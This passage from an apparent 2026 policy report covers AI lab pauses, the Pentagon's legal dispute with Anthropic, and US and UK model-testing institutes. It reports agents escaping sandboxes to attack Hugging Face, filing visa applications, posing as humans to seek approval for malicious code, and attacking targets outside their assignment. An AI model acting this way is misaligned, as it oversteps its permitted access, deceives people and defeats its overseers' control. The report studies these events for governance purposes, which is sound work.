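The old pledge was not a law either. Anthropic's own staff judged whether its safeguards were adequate, and the company could and did rewrite the policy. But the pledge was a public promise, so employees, trustees and journalists could hold the company to it and expect an explanation if it was broken. The company does not owe them that explanation under a policy that leaves its options open.

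Anthropic paused some work even though, according to Axios, it maintained on August 14 that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, disclosed that the company had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. After the visa applications came to light, it also cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026). That restriction is to last until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

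These steps were narrower than OpenAI's, and they left Anthropic free to continue its main training runs.

### Could a government have ordered a pause?

No public authority ordered any of these pauses, and none had a routine power to do so. In the United States, companies did not need an agency's approval for a training run or an internal test. A court could have issued an order if an attorney general or a victim had sued in time, but they would first have had to know about the danger. California did not sue OpenAI over the attacks until November, months after they had ended. Constantin pointed out that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed for the July attack.

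Officials had more influence over disclosure. After the visa incident, the White House's new AI task force demanded immediate notice of such events but named no penalty for failing to give it. MeriTalk reported in October that mandatory reporting was still under consideration. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, told companies whose products hack a website that "you are responsible". Holding companies responsible afterward can make them more careful, but it does not let officials stop a test that is going wrong.

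### Did self-restraint work?

In the spring, agents had been getting onto the internet for nearly eight weeks before OpenAI understood what they were doing. In September the company caught a similar escape quickly, stopped the run and then halted much more than the one model involved. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it was raising money and preparing for a stock market listing. Shareholders could not have forced the wider halt or the decision to shelve Astra.

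OpenAI also published a fairly unflattering account of its mistakes and allowed METR and Redwood to investigate how its models had behaved. A company that cared only about its reputation might have disclosed much less.

But most of this restraint came after a public scandal, when Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI and newspapers were covering every new incident. The decisions before July better show what a company does when only its own staff know of a danger. OpenAI did stop another internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox, shortly before the attack became public. But executives kept to the schedule when employees asked for better monitoring, and the tests continued after a team saw agents on the internet in May.

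The restarts are also a reason for doubt. OpenAI resumed its largest run on August 28 because it considered its new security requirements sufficient. Twenty-three days later, a model got onto the internet through a configuration error. The company's judgment may well have been reasonable given the information it had, but nobody outside the company could check it before training resumed. OpenAI promises to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and it alone decides when a risk has become acceptable again.

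Self-restraint therefore limited the damage after July but did not prevent it. An outside body with access to OpenAI's monitoring in May would have had no release date to meet and might have recognized the danger sooner, but it could also have missed the danger, as several teams inside the company did.

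## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the US government's legal powers

A few months before the pauses of summer 2026, which no government ordered, the US government used some of its strongest legal powers against Anthropic, a frontier developer. The dispute was about whose instructions a model follows. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

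### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

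Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and to hack adversaries, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

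In fall 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A law written when officials had to read records one by one may offer little protection once software can read all of them. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

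### The deadline

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

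Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

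That last order could have hurt Anthropic much more than losing its Pentagon contract. Google and Amazon supply much of Anthropic's computing, and both also work for the military. If Hegseth had enforced the order literally, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the order.

### The information behind the designation

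Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he said in his letters to the committees only that none were reasonably available.

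The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found that the memo rested on a basic misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected if the Pentagon had given it the chance. The government dropped the claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

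Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after the designation, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | 2011 defense law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
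|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

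Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2011 law is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

The appeals court in Washington had been more deferential to the government from the start. In April it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, two of its three judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic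 Ban*. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. But Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The two courts also read the evidence differently. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. Lin had found both kinds of evidence weak. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic promptly worked to resolve the problem. The government's only evidence of an objection to military operations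 was one executive's question to a software vendor, and Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority's reading of the law could extend to other frontier developers, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

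On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon work, though other federal agencies could still buy Claude.

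Winning the case may not bring back the Pentagon's business. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. The department planned to finish by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The appeals court ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued, shortly before that deadline.

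### Who should set the terms of military use?

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic, since voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's founders or trustees. Commanders also need to know in advance that their tools will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. In a war, an officer might then need the company's permission to act. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

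Anthropic's strongest argument is that a company may refuse a contract without being punished. The Pentagon had other suppliers to choose from. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the relationship with Anthropic broke down. The legal publication Lawfare pointed out that the government can drop a supplier through ordinary procurement, without using extraordinary powers.

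The Pentagon can insist on all lawful uses, Anthropic can decline, and each can look for another partner. The government went further when it labeled Anthropic a potential saboteur and tried to cut it off from other companies, and it gave no convincing security reason. But if all the leading developers imposed the same limits, the Pentagon would have no alternative among them, and a few executives would be setting military policy. Anthropic's position is easier to defend while competitors are willing to sell to the Pentagon without those limits.

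The phrase "all lawful uses" also doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. The executive branch usually makes that judgment first, often in secret, and a court may review it only years later. Davidson and colleagues recommend writing limits into the contract, which offers some protection. Hegseth tried to make Anthropic remove such limits by threatening to use the Defense Production Act.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

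Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it every few years. It lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, so an executive could go to prison even though the fine would be trivial for Anthropic.

Such an order might not have removed Anthropic's two restrictions. The Pentagon could have argued that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold, but with two contract clauses removed. However, Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. The government's case would have been weaker still if it had wanted Anthropic to train a new model that refused less, because that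 would have been a different product. Hegseth did not carry out his threat, so no court had to decide the question.

An order under the act binds the company but cannot make its researchers work, because the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude protects employees who quit. If enough of them quit, the government would have the same problem that OpenAI's board had in November 2023. The government could compel the company to deliver an existing model but might have no one to build the next one.

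The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government has not publicly used the act to force a priority contract on a frontier developer.

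These powers are better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. But the act lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities, so he could conceivably direct chips away from a training run. No president has tried this with AI.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property once he has declared an emergency over a serious foreign threat. He could use it to stop a developer from serving a hostile state's companies or taking their money. But the act covers only dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so he cannot use it to stop an American company from training a model with American money and chips.

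The Treasury has used this law to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, under rules that took effect in January 2025. No president has publicly used it to control an American frontier developer's models.

### Export controls and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Companies need a license to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement by writing to a single company, as it did to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can also count as an export, even inside the United States, so these rules can affect a company's domestic customers and staff. They do not stop Americans from training or using a model in the United States.

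On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was disabling two newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. It said the government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported.

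A public authority therefore required only part of the withdrawal. Anthropic also cut off American customers because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding flaws in software. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence of it. Without seeing the order or such evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the response.

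The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic confirmed this in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

This was the first known use of export controls of this kind, according to Greenberg Traurig. It took effect the same day, much faster than a lawsuit or a new law could have. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

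The order could have affected development too. Read literally, a ban on access by any non-US national would apply to foreign researchers on Anthropic's own staff. Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, so a ban lasting months could slow work on the next model.

### Procurement exclusion, invention secrecy and classification

The government can refuse to buy from a company and, under the supply-chain laws, stop contractors from using its products in certain government work. It cannot use those laws to ban the company's unrelated business. Agencies can also debar a contractor for misconduct or poor performance, but they normally have to give it notice and a chance to respond.

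Exclusion puts financial pressure on a company without directly changing its models. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Lin blocked most of the measures in March, before they could take full effect, so Anthropic's successful stock market listing in November does not prove they were harmless.

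Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The applicant can ask for compensation. Developers rarely need to patent their model weights or best training methods, because they can keep them secret, so the law gives the government little power over them. It also cannot force a company to hand over a model or stop research. The government has not publicly imposed such an order on a frontier developer, though it could have done so secretly.

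The executive order that governs classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so they cannot classify a company's private research just because it is dangerous. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even if a private researcher works it out alone.

Anthropic and other AI companies have nevertheless become subject to classification rules through contracts. Anthropic chose to undergo vetting so that it could support secret projects. The government can decide which employees may see that work and can withdraw their clearances, but it cannot use the same rules to take control of the company's other research.

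### The limit from the steel seizure case

In April 1952, a strike threatened to stop steel production during the Korean War. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

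Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered allowing such seizures in 1947 and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became more influential. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

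A president who seized OpenAI by decree would face much the same objection as Truman did. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Full nationalization would therefore probably need a new law, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners.

The steel case gives companies less protection when the government applies pressure as a customer. Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin's order cited the steel case but rejected this claim, because the company's brief references to procurement law did not show that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic won on free speech and due process instead. Lin also relied on the steel case to show that a court can stop officials from carrying out an unlawful presidential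 order even when the president is not a defendant.

### Control over access, but not over development

Between February and June 2026, the government threatened to force a contract on Anthropic, excluded it from defense work, and caused it to withdraw two of its models. These measures concerned what the military could do with Claude and who could use Anthropic's newest models. None regulated how a developer trains a model or tests it safely.

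The Fable 5 order came closest, because it responded to a reported weakness in a model's safeguards. But it restricted access and did not require Anthropic to stop training. Biden's reporting rule dealt with development more directly, although it gave the government only information and no power to intervene. Trump revoked the rule almost 18 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

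The explanation is partly the government's willingness to act and partly the law. The president acted within a day of Amodei's public refusal, but no federal agency ordered a halt after the July break-ins. If an official had learned in May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet during tests, he could have asked the company to stop, but he would have had to stretch a law written for wartime production, foreign trade or government purchasing to force it to.

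## The American and British institutes that test AI models

Before officials could have decided to halt OpenAI's tests in May 2026, they would have needed someone to tell them that agents were getting onto the internet and explain why it mattered. The American and British governments each have a small scientific body for this kind of work. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI now answers to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Both examine frontier models, often before release, but only with the developers' permission.

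UK AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI, but the companies whose models it tests are mostly American and can refuse it access. The US government has jurisdiction over those companies, but CAISI cannot block a release.

### Two institutes without legal powers

Britain founded its institute in November 2023, after hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a task force that had started work that April, and OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in early 2025. In July 2026, the government announced that it would abolish the science ministry that housed the institute and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*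 (2026).

The Biden administration created the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and has since renamed it again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name and duties. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. It is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so it both tests American models for dangers and defends them to foreign governments.

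| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | About $15 million | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Developers with agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Right to examine models used only inside a company | None | None |
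| Power to block a release | None | None |

The comparison of money and staff comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Unlike the European Union's AI Office, neither institute enforces a law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain would need new legislation to compel companies to share their models. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so a president can easily change what it does and who runs it. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

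### Money, pay and computing

CAISI's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Experts' highest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack was also $15 million, as much as the US government spends in a year on its main office for testing frontier models. UK AISI's budget would be a little under $90 million by Transformer's ratio, perhaps nearly twice as much per employee as CAISI's.

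Both institutes have hired well despite this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI pays less than the private sector, but its staff include former OpenAI and Google employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). One research director left Google DeepMind for the institute and called it a favorite job to date in *Reflections on AISI*. The director nevertheless decided to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit there. CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. Christiano has had to withdraw from all model evaluations since joining the OpenAI Foundation's board.

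Higher salaries would not solve all of these problems. The people best qualified to test a frontier model have usually worked for a company that makes one, which can create conflicts of interest. After what happened to Burns, candidates for CAISI also have to consider whether the White House will hold a former employer against them.

A shortage of computing power can distort test results. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may underestimate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An agent that fails a hacking task with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one. A poorly funded tester could therefore report in good faith that a model lacks a dangerous ability that a criminal with more money would find.

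Some officials and legislators want CAISI to have more resources. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that the House's spending ceiling allows. A draft of a broader bill would have authorized $100 million. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested after the November elections that the new Congress fund the center properly through legislation that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill. More money would let CAISI run better tests, but developers could still decline to take part.

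### What developers let the institutes see

The minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models since 2023, some before release and some after. According to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Commerce Department took down the web page describing them that month without explanation, according to Transformer.

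The institutes sometimes test versions of models that are not available to the public, as UK AISI did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. But voluntary agreements give the institutes no right to inspect a model that a company uses only for its own research. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a government tester would have needed an invitation from OpenAI to examine it. Of the five decisions about a model, the institutes are therefore best placed to inform the one about release.

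British legislators have had trouble finding out even which released models the institute had early access to. A member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. But five months later, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organizations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

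In September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left the committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members were away. The institute currently has no power to abuse, but if it ever gained the authority to stop a release, Parliament would need much better answers from it.

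### What the British tests found

UK AISI's best-known result comes from testing Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave the institute in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It also succeeded almost three-quarters of the time on another set of tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, MLex (2026) reported.

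Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If the true rate were 30% and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Anthropic formed an industry group, Project Glasswing, around the model and later limited a successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners in the group. The published result supports a cautious release, but it is not publicly known whether the result influenced Anthropic's choice or only confirmed what the company had already found.

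The institute's report of August 2026 covered 122 test runs and described behavior the institute had not been looking for. During routine hacking tests, agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took deceptive actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, The Indian Express reported, an agent invented online identities to pose as a human and ask for approval to run malicious code on a live website. The actions failed, and the institute stopped them.

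Both models were already in use by then, though in different versions, so the report came too late to affect their launch. It also showed that government testers, like developers, can fail to contain the agents they test. The agents had been able to reach people outside the test, as OpenAI's had in July. The institute caught them quickly and published an account, but a state that wants to test dangerous models needs secure facilities as well as experts.

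The test of GPT-6 Astra shows most clearly what an independent examination can add. UK AISI tested the model shortly before its release on September 3, a government spokesperson said in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute published results on September 28. With OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, Astra carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

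OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. When OpenAI re-created the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems, but Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different situations and UK AISI had removed a layer of protection. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the newer model stayed within its limits much more reliably, but the British figures suggest that this depends heavily on the task.

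OpenAI had planned its limits on Astra's hacking abilities before the British results became public, and there is no public sign that those results changed its decision to release the model. Customers learned of the results 25 days after the launch.

Testing can still affect a model without delaying it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, according to Transformer. A developer that learns of a weakness before release can fix it. This is probably the institute's main practical influence, and it works only when the developer agrees that the weakness matters.

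### What the American tests found

CAISI's main published evaluations are of Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported shortcomings and security risks in models from DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. It has since assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also evaluated Kimi K3 with AISI, and the two institutes found that the model was behind the leading American models in hacking ability.

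These evaluations could not have stopped a release, since anyone could already download the models' weights. They can help American companies and agencies decide whether to use the models. CAISI also has an agreement with the federal government's purchasing agency to evaluate AI before agencies buy it, according to NIST. A developer whose model failed could lose a sale, which gives CAISI a little leverage that does not depend on a power to block releases.

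Outsiders know much less about CAISI's work on American models. AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 together before its full release in December 2024. But in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, Transformer reported. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because its findings help other researchers. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out later, so the restriction was not a permanent ban on all publication.

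An executive order of June 2 had already given the most sensitive work to other officials. It required the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. The NSA knows far more about hacking than a small civilian office does, so the government may well be better informed. But Congress and the public would find it harder to tell whether officials had acted on the evidence.

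The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 that month revealed a more basic problem. Transformer reports that CAISI's tests had little effect on the outcome, even though CAISI was part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the controls were imposed, and its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. The decision emerged from a contest to influence the president among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and others. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to restore access.

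The administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, again without including CAISI in the discussions. So the US government changed release decisions in 2026, though its testers had no power to do so. A bigger budget would not have given CAISI a place in those discussions. Its expertise can affect release decisions only if the officials who make them are willing, or required, to listen.

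### When Washington controlled British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model and that comparable American organizations did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had the model.

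On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Narayan then announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He added that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology.

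A 17-day delay does little harm if no model is released in the meantime, but just before a launch it could use up all of the institute's testing time. The British government had no legal means of overruling the White House's request and had to persuade Washington to drop it.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Losing the British tests would therefore also leave American officials with less information about their own companies' models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, and the British market is large enough that most developers would hesitate to leave it. But such a law could not cover a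 model that a company used only inside the United States, and a developer might launch in Britain later than elsewhere.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute calls it "unserious" to base British strategy on UK AISI for more than two years. He expects Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts against that prediction for now, since the White House gave way fairly quickly. But UK AISI's access still depends on political goodwill that its scientists can do little to secure.

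### Rehearsing a crisis

A government can learn what a model can do by testing it. In an emergency, senior officials would also have to decide within hours how to respond, and most have never faced a crisis caused by AI. The research organization RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI" to rehearse such decisions. Participants play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group has to recommend a response.

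By October 2025, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven. The participants included policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. In another, used in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. The pandemic scenario ran ten times, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts taking part.

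The exercises are meant to identify the decisions, capabilities and plans that a government would need, and Girven does not present them as predictions. They have made senior officials at least think about such events, which officials in many other governments have not done. But in an exercise the organizers tell officials what is happening. Nine months after RAND published its account of the rogue-agent scenario, real agents broke into Hugging Face, and for several days not even OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Even a well-rehearsed committee could not have discussed the break-in until a company reported it.

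Detailed plans are less advanced. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides presented in May and subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", describes NIST's and CAISI's work on how the federal government should respond to AI failures. CAISI has since issued voluntary recommendations to developers for dealing with incidents during training and testing.

The Pentagon has its own body for longer-term questions, at least in law. The defense act for fiscal 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). Its members, top military and civilian leaders, are to study what AGI and other advanced AI would mean for the armed forces (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*,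 2025) and write the department's policy for evaluating such systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

A month before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to stress the committee's importance for competition with China. Hegseth received the letter on the day he signed the designation that shut Anthropic out of military work. No report from the committee was publicly known by early December. It may have worked in secret, which would be normal for the Pentagon, but then its existence is little evidence of how well prepared the department is. In June, a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have required the Pentagon's chief AI officer to prepare for AGI as well.

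### Could outsiders do the testing?

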